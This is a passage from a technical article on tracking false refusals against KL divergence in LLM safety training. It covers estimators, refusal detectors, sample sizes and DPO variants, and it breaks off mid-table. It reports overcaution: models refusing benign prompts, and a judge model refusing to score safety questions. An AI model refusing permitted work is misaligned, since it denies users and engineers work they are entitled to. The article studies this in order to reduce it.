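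Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, compared the two directions in safety training and did count false refusals. Their method uses a frozen copy of the model as a teacher. The teacher receives each prompt with an added instruction to refuse if the prompt is harmful and answer directly if it is benign. The model in training sees only the prompt and writes a response. Training reduces the KL between the two models' predictions at each token of that response. The results for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, were as follows.

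| Divergence used in training | Benign prompts refused | Harmful responses to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1.7% | 65.9% |
| Forward KL, from teacher to student | 10.3% | 11.8% |
| Reverse KL, from student to teacher | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Equal mixture | 6.4% | 15.4% |

The settings that produced fewer harmful responses also produced more false refusals. Fu and colleagues chose the mixture for their main experiments because users notice false refusals most. The differences between the three settings are hard to interpret, though. On both measures, the mixture falls outside the range of its two ingredients, where one would expect it to fall between them. The researchers also did only one training run per setting. In another test on the same model, in which they varied the number of benign training prompts, the refusal rate on one of their two benign benchmarks had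 a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

These results also don't show which direction of KL suits a budget. Fu and colleagues measure divergence from a teacher that has been told to behave differently, so reducing it moves the model away from its starting point, whereas a budget keeps the model close to that point. Their comparison shows that the direction may affect false refusals, but not what would happen if engineers capped forward or reverse KL from a fixed reference.

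### Divergence by token position

A language model writes one token at a time, and the divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token:

KL( π || π_ref ) = E[ Σ_t KL( π(·|y_<t) || π_ref(·|y_<t) ) ]

Here y_<t is the part of the response before token t, and the expectation is over responses sampled from the trained policy. Tang and Munos use this identity to separate the divergence of a response from the per-token terms that training code usually uses.

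In early chat models, safety training mostly changed the first few tokens of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with their base models in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Using 330 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmful answer, they measured the KL divergence between each chat model and its base model at each position in the answer. It was much higher at the first few tokens than later. The Llama chat model also started 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

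A second experiment helps explain this. The Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, so safety training only had to make it start one.

Later work found that divergence was also concentrated in the opening tokens of a newer model, and that this concentration depends on the training method. Fu and colleagues compared Qwen3-0.6B with and without the safety instruction, on 500 of the model's own responses to harmful prompts. The divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and declined after about the 30th. It was especially high at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version of DPO suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses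 about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression across the three models tested was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO.

However, the staged method may barely affect reverse KL. The later tokens in that experiment belong to unsafe responses the model should avoid. Reverse KL averages over the trained model's own responses, so if the model nearly always refuses, its behavior halfway through an unsafe answer contributes almost nothing to the average. Forward KL would reflect changes in that behavior if the reference policy often gave such answers.

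How engineers combine the token divergences matters as much as where the divergence falls. Suppose a model gives a 40-token refusal to one prompt and a 400-token answer to another, and the token divergences add up to 4 nats in each response. The average per response is 4 nats. Averaging over the tokens of each response and then over the two responses gives 0.055 nats per token, while pooling all 440 tokens and averaging once gives 0.018. Both per-token figures would fall further if the answer became longer but its total divergence stayed the same.

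Per-response totals are better for a budget on refusals, since the bound that links divergence to refusal rates applies to whole responses. But they also include every change of wording in a long answer. An engineer could reduce this effect by summing the divergence over only the first ten or twenty tokens. The expected sum over the opening can't exceed the divergence of the whole response. If the opening is enough to identify a refusal, the same bound applies to the shorter sum. The shorter sum would miss refusals that come after a model has begun to answer, or after a reasoning model's long passage of working.

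### Estimating the divergence from samples

Most training code estimates the divergence with one of three formulas popularised by John Schulman, the lead author of the PPO paper. If u is the trained policy's probability for a sampled response divided by the reference policy's probability, they are

k1 = log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = log u + 1/u − 1

Engineers usually apply KL estimators to each token, but the estimators work the same way on whole responses. If refusals on a prompt have risen from 2% to 50%, and we treat "refuse" and "answer" as the only two responses, the true reverse KL is 1.27 nats.

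| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value when the sample is a refusal | 3.22 | 5.18 | 2.26 |
| Value when the sample is an answer | −0.67 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Average over many samples | 1.27 | 2.70 | 1.27 |

On average, k1 and k3 give the right value, while k2 gives more than twice that. The k2 estimate is more accurate when the two policies are close. If refusals had risen only from 2% to 3%, it would be about 14% too high.

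The usual argument for k3 is that it is less noisy. In this example its standard deviation is 0.99, compared with 1.95 for k1. Like the true divergence, k3 is also never negative, whereas k1 returns −0.67 if every sampled response is an answer. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* criticises simple sampling estimates for being noisy and sometimes negative. It proposes a Rao–Blackwellized estimator, which replaces part of the random sampling with an exact average. In a language model, this means adding up the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position instead of using only the sampled token.

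But k3 can fail badly when a model refuses almost everything. Suppose refusals have risen from 2% to 99.9%, a true reverse KL of 3.90 nats, and an engineer samples 100 responses. About nine times out of ten, all 100 will be refusals, and k1 will give 3.91 while k3 gives only 2.93. If one response is an answer, k1 falls slightly to 3.80, but k3 jumps to 12.6 because the reference policy was 980 times as likely to give that answer. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that k3 can have infinite variance when the two distributions differ greatly in their tails.

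According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the documentation for one implementation of k3, the estimate is unbiased only if the tokens were sampled from the policy that the KL averages over. On other text, k3 still gives a nonnegative measure of difference, but it estimates neither forward nor reverse KL. For example, an engineer who scores the preferred and rejected responses in a DPO dataset would get a number that could be mistaken for a KL estimate but has no connection to the bound on refusals.

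### When the estimate becomes a training loss

Training code often uses the same formula to measure divergence and to penalise it, but a formula that estimates the divergence well can give the wrong gradient. Reverse KL depends on the policy through both the log ratio for each response and how often each response is sampled, while automatic differentiation of a sampled estimate accounts only for the log ratio.

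Tang and Munos show that putting k1 directly in the loss adds random noise but no pull towards the reference policy. The reference policy's probability is a constant, so the gradient of k1 is just the gradient of log π. That gradient averages to exactly zero over the policy's own samples, because the probabilities always add up to one. The logged KL could still be accurate even though the loss term does not pull the policy towards the reference.

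Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient of reverse KL, even though k2 overestimated the divergence above. Differentiating k3, the version in GRPO, gives the gradient of forward KL instead. PPO subtracts k1 from the reward and treats k1 as a fixed number, which also gives the correct gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses a single term with the value of k3 and the gradient of k2.

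Liu and colleagues compare how strongly the two penalties pull a single response back toward the reference policy. The correct gradient pulls in proportion to log u, whereas k3 in the loss pulls in proportion to 1 − 1/u, which never exceeds 1. If a refusal has become 25 times as likely as it was under the reference policy (u = 25), the correct pull is 3.2 and the k3 pull is 0.96. At 1,000 times, they are 6.9 and 0.999. The k3 penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the correct one, on stock refusals that the reference policy would almost never have given.

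The direction of the KL penalty can change the refusal rate at which training settles. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under a forward KL penalty as β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With a starting refusal rate of 2% and a refusal bonus of 2β, this policy refuses 52% of the time, compared with 13% under a reverse KL penalty. With a bonus of 8β, the forward penalty gives the lower rate, 88% compared with 98%. Two teams could therefore use the same β and the same reward but train toward very different models. These figures treat the response as a single choice, whereas GRPO applies k3 to each token of responses sampled from the current policy. Tang and Munos show that the resulting gradient is not the exact gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

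In experiments, the effect depended on how far the model was from the reference policy. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with a beta of 0.001. The k3 loss and the correct gradient produced similar rewards at each level of KL, probably because forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when two policies are close. Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter one, starting from a large divergence. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while the k3 loss made little progress.

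*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, but it was unstable with k1 in the loss and collapsed with k3 in the reward. Of the four, only k1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, and the resulting models performed better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. None of these experiments measured refusals.

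These gradient results assume that the responses come from the current policy. Engineers often reuse responses from a slightly older policy to save time, and they then have to weight each response by how much its probability has changed. Liu and colleagues found that implementations that put the KL term in the loss commonly omit this weighting. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the weights that each version of the KL needs.

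An engineer who wants to keep to a budget should therefore measure the divergence separately from the training loss, using new responses sampled from the current policy. For a model that may be close to refusing everything, the k1 estimator or an exact sum over the vocabulary is safer than k3.

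## Measuring refusals alongside divergence

An engineer can't tell from divergence alone whether a model has begun to refuse harmless prompts. The engineer also has to count refusals at the same checkpoints, on three sets of prompts: ordinary benign, borderline and harmful. The log then has seven numbers per checkpoint: a refusal rate and a divergence for each set, plus the rate of harmful compliance (how often the model actually helps with a harmful request). The log should start with the reference policy.

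Models usually start refusing borderline prompts much earlier than ordinary ones. By the time a model refuses ordinary prompts, it has started to refuse nearly everything. Harmful compliance needs a separate count because a response that doesn't refuse may still be evasive, off-topic or useless.

Testing only harmful prompts can hide a rise in overrefusal. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested open models on harmful prompts in 60 languages and on benign prompts built from the same templates. Between two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, unsafe answers to translated harmful prompts fell from 10.1% to 1.9%, while refusals of the benign prompts rose from 10.2% to 25.1%.

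Counting refusals takes little extra work because engineers can use the responses they sample for reverse KL. If they save the text, they can rescore it when a refusal detector turns out to be faulty.

### Detecting a refusal

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes three ways to detect refusals automatically. String matching looks for stock phrases such as "I cannot". A classifier is a model trained specifically to label responses. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that labels them according to written instructions.

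*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared refusal detectors with human labels on 200 responses from 32 models, 94 of which were refusals. A list of 31 phrases caught 53 of the refusals and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 106 responses. The judge released with *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test set of unsafe requests, caught 87 refusals and wrongly flagged 13 responses. GPT-4o was the most accurate, matching 94% of the human labels.

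When refusals are rare, wrongly flagged answers can outnumber real refusals. Suppose a model truly refuses 2% of benign prompts and the detectors make errors at the rates above. The phrase list would give a refusal rate of 4.8%, and the SORRY-Bench judge would give 14%. If the true rate doubled to 4%, these rates would rise only to 5.9% and 15.5%. The detectors' error rates come from responses to biosecurity prompts and may not carry over to other benign prompts, so engineers should check a detector on their own data. They can also read every flagged response, which would be about 35 out of 250 even with the SORRY-Bench judge.

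People don't always agree on what counts as a refusal either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) had three people label responses to XSTest. On the responses where they reached a consensus, the WildGuard classifier agreed with them 96.3% of the time, compared with 90.0% for string matching. On the full set, WildGuard agreed with the majority label 89.5% of the time.

A detector's bias can also change as the model changes, which is a more serious problem for a training log. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) measured how often Gemma models refused XSTest's safe prompts. For the base model, string matching counted 1 refusal in 250 prompts (0.4%), while the LlamaGuard-3 classifier counted 8 (3.2%). For the fine-tuned models, string matching usually gave the higher rate. The paper attributes this to base models not reliably using stock refusal phrases. A model that only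 learned to phrase its existing refusals in the standard way would therefore seem to refuse more often under string matching.

If an evaluation fails to recognize a refusal, it counts the response as a safety failure on a harmful prompt and as a success on a benign one. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) trained a small Brazilian Portuguese model that appeared not to refuse 6 of 218 harmful prompts. When they read the six responses, they found four refusals in unexpected wording and only one real case of harmful compliance.

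Judges can fail without anyone noticing. Menezes and colleagues used Claude to score answers on a general benchmark, and it refused to score two of the six safety questions, regardless of what the tested model had answered. The average therefore covered only four questions, and the same thing had happened in all eight of the project's earlier reports. A log should include the number of responses the judge left unscored.

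The best judge also depends on what engineers want to count. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compared GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 on 100 human-labelled examples, and neither was better at every part of the labelling. The judge's instructions included 25 other labelled examples, none of which were used to test it.

### Partial refusals and doubtful prompts

Engineers need to decide how to score partial refusals before training starts, because changing the rule mid-run could look like a large change in behaviour. String matching is a poor guide because, as *PL-Guard* (2026) points out, it can count caveats and hedged answers as partial refusals. *PL-Guard* instead used a judge to label each response as compliance, partial refusal, refusal or unclear. Keeping the four counts separate lets engineers calculate the refusal rate with or without partial refusals.

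Some supposedly false refusals may be reasonable because the prompt isn't clearly benign. When Neuwinger and colleagues had safety experts check their data, the experts endorsed 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones. They often thought a softened or fictional version of a harmful prompt still read as harmful. Wrong labels can badly distort the refusal rate at any one checkpoint, but they distort the change between checkpoints less if the prompts stay the same. Even then, some of the added refusals may be ones the engineers would want.

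### What greedy decoding hides

Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. This makes results easier to repeat but can hide a rising probability of refusal. Suppose a model has one possible refusal and one possible answer to a prompt. Greedy decoding gives the answer whether the refusal probability is 2% or 49%, but gives the refusal every time at 51%. If several answers share the remaining probability, the switch to refusal can happen well below 50%.

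Greedy decoding can thus create a false threshold in divergence. On a prompt with a 2% starting refusal rate, it would show no refusals until the reverse KL reached about 1.27 nats, and only refusals after that. This looks like the pattern that the case for a divergence budget relies on, even though the underlying probability rises fastest at the start. The bound on refusals also fails for greedy responses. Moving the refusal probability from 49% to 51% takes only 0.0008 nats but raises the greedy refusal rate from zero to 100%.

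Studies of harmful prompts differ on how much decoding matters. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model switched between refusing and complying when given the same prompt again. The average was 7.8% at temperature 0, which is nominally greedy, and 19.4% at temperature 1, where the model samples from its unmodified probabilities. Judging each prompt by a single response misclassified 7.6% of prompts. *SORRY-Bench* retested six models with greedy decoding and found no significant difference from temperature 0.7 in how often they fulfilled unsafe requests. Both findings can be true because switches in opposite directions cancel out in an overall rate.

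That cancellation is less likely during safety training, which may raise the refusal probability on many borderline prompts at once. Engineers can avoid the problem by sampling several responses per prompt at temperature 1, so that the responses come from the same distribution the KL divergence describes.

### The probability of a refusal opening

Engineers can also track refusals without generating any text. They give the model a prompt followed by an opening such as "I cannot" and measure the probability it assigns to those words. Adding the probabilities of several openings gives the chance that a response starts with one of them, as long as no opening is the beginning of another. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the likelihood of one fixed refusal sentence, alongside the refusal rate in generated responses.

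The opening probability is a useful early signal because it has no sampling noise on a given prompt. A rise from 2% to 4% on every prompt in a set is visible immediately, but it might not show up when sampling one response per prompt. The earlier bound on refusals also applies to the opening probability.

The opening probability can be misleading. A model may switch to a refusal that isn't on the list, or start a helpful reply with "I'm sorry to hear that". A reasoning model may work through the request at length before its reply begins, so the probability straight after the prompt is a poor predictor of whether it will refuse. Engineers should periodically check the opening probability against refusals in sampled responses.

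### Why a DPO margin can mislead

The DPO reward margin, which many engineers already log, can look excellent even when refusals haven't changed. The margin is the input to the logistic function in the DPO loss, and it includes a factor of beta.

Menezes and colleagues tried DPO three times, twice on the first generation of Manacá and once on the second, and each time the model still complied with harmful requests. One attempt used preference pairs from an existing Portuguese dataset, and another used about 28,400 third-party pairs and a further dataset. The most revealing attempt paired refusals with harmful answers the model had given. Its margin reached 1.03 and its training accuracy about 100%, meaning that training had favoured the refusal in nearly every pair. Yet the model refused none of 16 new harmful prompts. With so few prompts, the true refusal rate could be as high as 19%, but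 this is still a very poor result for a run with almost perfect training metrics.

Dividing the numbers by beta, which was 0.1, makes them easier to interpret. The log-probability of the training refusals had risen by an average of 8.5 nats, making a typical one about 4,900 times as likely as before. The rejected answers had become about one-sixth as likely. But an exact sequence of words can still be very improbable after such an increase. A 30-token refusal that started at e⁻⁴⁰ would rise to only about 2 in 100 trillion. Many other harmful answers could also replace the rejected one.

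Menezes and colleagues explain the failure by looking at the first token. The margin compares two fixed sequences, but the model's behaviour depends on the first token it generates in its own response. If the model strongly tends to comply and the dataset is small, DPO can separate the two sequences without changing that token.

The same run illustrates why log ratios on a DPO dataset can't replace a KL estimate. The log ratios averaged 8.5 nats on the training refusals, but the reverse KL, which the study did not measure, might have been close to zero.

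Supervised fine-tuning on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general instruction data, did change the model. The first version trained this way on the second-generation model used only 10.6% general data. It refused all 16 harmful test prompts but also half of the 34 benign ones. The final version used 48.3% general data and more examples of helping people in a crisis. On a larger test set, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 benign ones.

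### How many prompts a measurement needs

XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few to detect small changes in overrefusal. If a model refuses 5 of them, the measured rate is 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9% to 4.6%. The table gives Wilson intervals, a standard choice for proportions, calculated from one response per prompt.

| Measured refusal rate | 250 prompts | 1,300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
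| 2% | 0.9% to 4.6% | 1.4% to 2.9% |
| 4% | 2.2% to 7.2% | 3.1% to 5.2% |

If the true refusal rate rises from 2% to 4%, a comparison of two independent sets of 250 prompts has only about a 25% chance of showing a significant difference. With 1,300 prompts in each set, which OR-Bench is large enough to supply, the chance is about 85%.

Using the same prompts at both checkpoints helps because engineers can then run McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts where the result changed. XSTest is still too small. In the best case, where the model keeps refusing the original 5 prompts and adds 5 new ones, the exact p-value is 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

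Sampling ten responses per prompt sometimes helps too. If every prompt has a 2% chance of a refusal, ten responses to each of 250 prompts give as much information as one response to each of 2,500 prompts. But if the model always refuses the same 5 prompts and never refuses the others, the extra responses add no information about how it would treat new prompts.

The Manacá study shows how easily a small test set can produce a false turning point. Menezes and colleagues varied the share of general data in the training mix from 10% to 60% while keeping the refusal and helpful examples fixed. Overrefusal fell from 32.4% to 5.9% as the share rose to 50%, then climbed to 11.8% at 60%. The test set had 34 benign prompts, so the final rise was only two extra refusals. The initial fall, from 11 refusals to 2, is much harder to attribute to chance. The researchers call the turning point exploratory.

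The final comparison used a larger benign set of 184 prompts. This was enough to distinguish Manacá's 9.2% refusal rate from another model's 21.2%, but not from a third model's 14.1%. Manacá and a fourth model, Tucano2-qwen, each refused 17 prompts, but had no refused prompts in common. Engineers should log the result for each prompt as well as the overall rates, because the rates alone don't show such differences.

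### Differences between seeds

Testing on more prompts gives a more precise refusal rate for one model but doesn't show how much the rate would vary if engineers repeated the training. The random seed affects things like the order of the training data, so runs with otherwise identical settings can end with different refusal rates. In one study of matched harmful and benign prompts, XSTest results differed by up to 8 percentage points between seeds.

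Variation between seeds matters most when engineers compare settings, such as two values of beta. Suppose the standard deviation of the refusal rate between seeds is 4 points. To detect a 2-point difference between two settings with 80% probability, engineers would need about 63 runs at each setting, even if they measured every model perfectly. Few teams can do that many runs, so comparisons based on one run per setting can reveal only large effects. Within a single run, engineers can still tell whether refusals have risen since an earlier checkpoint, but the next run may not follow the same path.

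### Reading the log

The table applies to divergence and refusals measured on the same benign prompts, with the harmful prompts used as a check.

| Divergence | Refusals | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rise | Refusal training may be spilling over | How much of the divergence comes from refusals |
| Rises | Flat | Tone, length or content is changing | Missed refusals, greedy decoding, opening probabilities |
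| Flat | Rise | A small shift towards refusing, or a measurement error | Whether the rise exceeds the bound |
| Flat | Flat | Little has changed on benign prompts | Whether the model now refuses harmful prompts |

When refusals and divergence both rise, engineers can estimate how much of the divergence comes from the refusals. If refusals go from 2% to 10% and the average divergence is 0.5 nats, an increase spread evenly over all prompts would account for only 0.084 nats. If the model always refuses about 8% of the prompts and treats the rest as before, the refusals account for at least 0.32 nats. The probabilities of the opening words on individual prompts help to distinguish these cases. Even when refusals account for most of the divergence, a lower cap on divergence might stop the model from learning to refuse harmful prompts before it prevented the false refusals.

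If refusals rise while divergence seems flat, engineers can compare the measured divergence with the minimum that the bound requires for that rise. If the measured value is lower by more than sampling error can explain, this suggests a mistake such as averaging the KL over tokens or counting refusals in greedy responses.

When neither changes, the model's responses to harmful prompts show whether the training worked. If the model now refuses them, the training has had the intended effect with little spillover. If it still complies, as Manacá did after DPO, the overrefusal rate is low only because the training hasn't worked.

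### What laboratories publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed benign refusals in model documentation from September 2026, but gave little information that outsiders could compare with divergence.

Anthropic writes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests". In tests of coding and computer-use agents without production safeguards, Opus 5.5 helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model evaluated, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely over-refused benign requests on sensitive topics, and that model's card has a separate section on benign requests.

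OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots models by how safely they respond to harmful requests and how helpful they are on legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that Astra improves on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in this trade-off and is less likely to refuse harmless requests or add unnecessary caveats. The accompanying text gives no refusal rate.

Google publishes only the change in unjustified refusals between models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports a rise of 1.1 percentage points compared with Gemini 3.7 Flash. The company describes unjustified refusals as low but gives neither the rate nor the number of test prompts. If the starting rate were 2%, engineers would need about 3,200 prompts per model to detect a rise of that size reliably. An earlier card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, lists a 10.4% reduction relative to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google warns that results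 from different cards aren't directly comparable, so readers can't add up these changes to track overrefusal across generations.

Google gives no divergence figure for Gemini 3.8 Flash, although it built the model on Gemini 3.7 Flash, which could have served as a reference policy. OpenAI doesn't give one in its discussion of overrefusal in Astra either, and the contents list of the Mythos 5.1 card has no entry for divergence.

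## Sweeping the penalty to find where false refusals rise

A single training run shows how refusals and divergence change together at one penalty strength, beta. Engineers can repeat the training with several values of beta and compare the resulting models to see whether false refusals start to rise at a particular divergence. Statisticians call such a series of models, ordered from strong penalty to weak, a *regularisation path*.

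### Running the sweep

Each run should use the same reference policy, data and number of training steps, so that only beta changes. Halving beta from one run to the next covers a wide range in few runs, but it can skip the range where refusals rise sharply. In the earlier example of a prompt with a 2% starting refusal rate and a one-point bonus for refusing, halving beta from 0.5 to 0.25 raised the refusal rate from 13% to 53%. An extra run at a beta of 0.35 would help fill the gap, with a refusal rate of 26% and a KL divergence of 0.47 nats from the reference policy.

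The engineers then plot refusals of borderline prompts and harmful compliance against the measured divergence. Plotting them against beta would be misleading, because models trained with the same beta can have very different refusal rates. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained four models from the same reference policy using different versions of DPO, all with a beta of 0.1. The versions differed mainly in how the researchers chose and ordered the preference pairs. One model refused none of XSTest's safe prompts, even partly, while another refused 12.4%.

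If the case for a divergence budget is right, false refusals will stay flat at first and then climb as the model moves further from its reference policy, and harmful compliance will have fallen before the climb begins. The budget should be set between the point where harmful compliance has fallen and the point where false refusals start to climb. If harmful compliance falls only where false refusals climb, any budget will sacrifice either safety or helpfulness. Engineers should also repeat the sweep with new seeds and a different data mix, because they can't use the threshold to plan the next run if it changes each time.

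### Estimating the path from one trained model

Each penalty setting in the sweep normally requires a full training run. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to approximate the other settings with only the reference policy and one trained model, by mixing the two models' predictions as they generate text.

The derivation starts from the exact solution to the penalised objective, written here as π_β for a penalty of β. Rearranging the solution gives

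exp( r(x, y) / β ) = Z(x) · π_β(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

Suppose the engineers had used a penalty of β/λ instead. The reward would then enter the solution as exp(λr/β), which is the left-hand side above raised to the power λ. Substituting the right-hand side removes the reward, and Z(x) disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one:

π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_β(y|x)^λ

Every policy on the path is therefore a geometric mixture of the reference and any one trained policy. A λ of 0 gives the reference, and a λ of 1 gives the trained policy. Setting λ to 0.5 is equivalent to doubling the penalty, and setting it to 2 is equivalent to halving it. If training raised a prompt's refusal rate from 2% to 53%, the mixture refuses 13% of the time at a λ of 0.5 and 98% at a λ of 2.

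Nobody can compute this mixture exactly for a language model, because rescaling it means summing over every possible response. Liu and colleagues mix the models one token at a time instead:

next-token probabilities = softmax( λ · h_trained + (1−λ) · h_ref )

Here h is a model's logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next token, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The token-level version is an approximation because it ignores what comes later in the response. In the exact mixture, each next token has an extra weight, the sum of π_ref^(1−λ) · π_β^λ over all possible continuations of the response. For λ between 0 and 1, this weight is 1 if both models would continue identically and lower otherwise.

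Dropping the weight can distort the refusal rate. For example, on the same prompt with a λ of 0.5, training might leave the wording of refusals alone but change the style of answers so much that their weight is only 0.5. The token-level version would still refuse 13% of the time, but the exact mixture would refuse 23%. The token-level version is exact when the two models differ only in the first token, so it may work fairly well for refusals in models like the early ones Qi and colleagues studied, where safety training mostly changed the opening tokens.

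The derivation also assumes that the trained model is the true optimum for its beta, which real training rarely reaches. A model retrained at another beta could therefore differ from the mixed one. Liu and colleagues still found that mixed models behaved very much like retrained ones in experiments that included summarisation and dialogue. To illustrate the method, they asked a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at a λ of 0, disapproved of crime and then offered a general overview at one sixth, and advised strongly against the idea at 1. The text began to lose coherence at 10, so large extrapolations beyond the trained model are unreliable.

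Running two models doubles the memory and time needed to generate text. Averaging the models' weights avoids this but performs worse. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixture to find promising penalty strengths and then retraining only at those. The method is also convenient for studying overrefusal because both models' logits are available at every token, so engineers can calculate each token's divergence from the reference exactly. The resulting curve will look smooth because every point comes from the same training run, but a second run could produce a different curve.

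### A reported threshold of 6

The most direct report of a divergence threshold for false refusals is one sentence in an appendix to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) compared PPO, DPO and two other methods for training an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples. For PPO, they copied an existing set-up and tuned only the KL penalty. They kept the divergence below 6 because at higher values they saw "a steep rise of the number of false refusals".

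They give no curve, unit or estimator for this observation. They also don't report how many runs went above 6, how high the refusals rose, or which prompts they used to measure the divergence.

The figure is probably a total per response, in nats. A divergence of 6 nats per token would mean that the reference policy typically assigned each token about 1/400 of the probability that the trained model did, and such text would hardly resemble the reference's own. But a cap of 6 nats per response doesn't guarantee few false refusals, because a model could stay within it and still refuse every prompt that the reference policy refused more than 0.25% of the time. If false refusals did stay low until 6 nats, that result came from this particular training, since the cap alone doesn't ensure it.

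The table shows the final results at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses by comparing them with reference answers. "Best of 16" is the response that PPO's reward model scored highest among 16 samples from the starting model.

| | Starting model | Best of 16 | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False refusals** | | | | |
| AlpacaFarm | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 1.4% | 1.5% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
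| Sequential instructions | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Reddit summaries | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| **Harmful prompts answered** | | | | |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19.5% | 8.0% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| BeaverTails | 58.1% | 45.3% | 17.9% | 11.0% |
| DataAdvisor | 91.3% | 73.9% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

PPO made the model much safer and left false refusals almost unchanged on three of the four benign sets. On the fourth, AlpacaEval, refusals rose from about 11 to 42 out of 805 prompts. At a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding, the PPO model refused about 7 of the same prompts. Low-temperature testing may therefore hide a rise in the probability of refusal here, although the evidence is a single result.

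All four benign sets contain ordinary requests, so the PPO model could have refused many borderline prompts while still producing these figures.

The best-of-16 results use the same reward model as PPO, so they give a rough second point on the divergence axis. By the usual formula, picking the best of 16 moves a model at most 1.8 nats from its starting point. At that distance false refusals hadn't risen, but the model still answered 74% of the DataAdvisor prompts. In this experiment, a cap of about 2 nats on every prompt would probably have kept false refusals low but left the model unsafe.

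### Suan and the limits of beta in DPO

Beta controls divergence less well in DPO and related methods, which train on fixed pairs of responses, than in PPO. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) tested this on eight base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They first used the Alpaca dataset to teach each model to follow instructions and kept the result as the reference policy. They then trained it on pairs of safe and unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF, using DPO, IPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan.

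The methods differ in when they stop pushing the two responses apart. Let m be how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, in nats, compared with the reference policy. DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows. IPO (Identity Preference Optimization) minimises the squared difference between m and a fixed target, so it penalises overshooting the target as much as falling short by the same amount.

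SafeDPO puts the safe response first in every pair and discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe. It also adds a margin to the loss. DPO's push on a pair starts at half its maximum strength and weakens as m grows. With Kim and colleagues' beta of 0.1 and margin of 10, SafeDPO's push on a safe–unsafe pair doesn't drop to half strength until m reaches 100 nats. The same beta therefore allows far more movement in SafeDPO than in DPO.

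Suan's loss has two parts:

L = −log σ( log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) + τ ) + β · Σ log cosh( ½ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) )

The first part compares the probabilities of the two responses without reference to the starting model. Its push fades once the preferred response is clearly more likely. With τ = 1, the push is at 27% of its maximum when the two responses are equally likely and close to zero when the preferred one leads by 10 nats. In many safety pairs, the preferred response may already be much more likely when training starts, because a short refusal usually has a higher total probability than a long harmful answer. DPO, by contrast, pushes equally hard on every pair at the start.

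The second part, summed over both responses, pulls each one's probability back towards its value under the reference policy. For small changes the pull grows with the size of the change, but it never exceeds β/2. Cherednichenko and Klypa chose this limit so that the pull wouldn't overwhelm the rest of the training. Unlike a KL penalty, this part acts only on the two responses in each pair, so it doesn't limit how far the model drifts on other responses.

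The next table averages their results over the eight models. The OR-Bench column uses 1,320 hard prompts, and HarmBench is a set of harmful requests.

| | XSTest safe prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused | HarmBench attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 4.2% | 1.9% | 39.6% |
| IPO | 7.1% | 4.0% | 26.3% |
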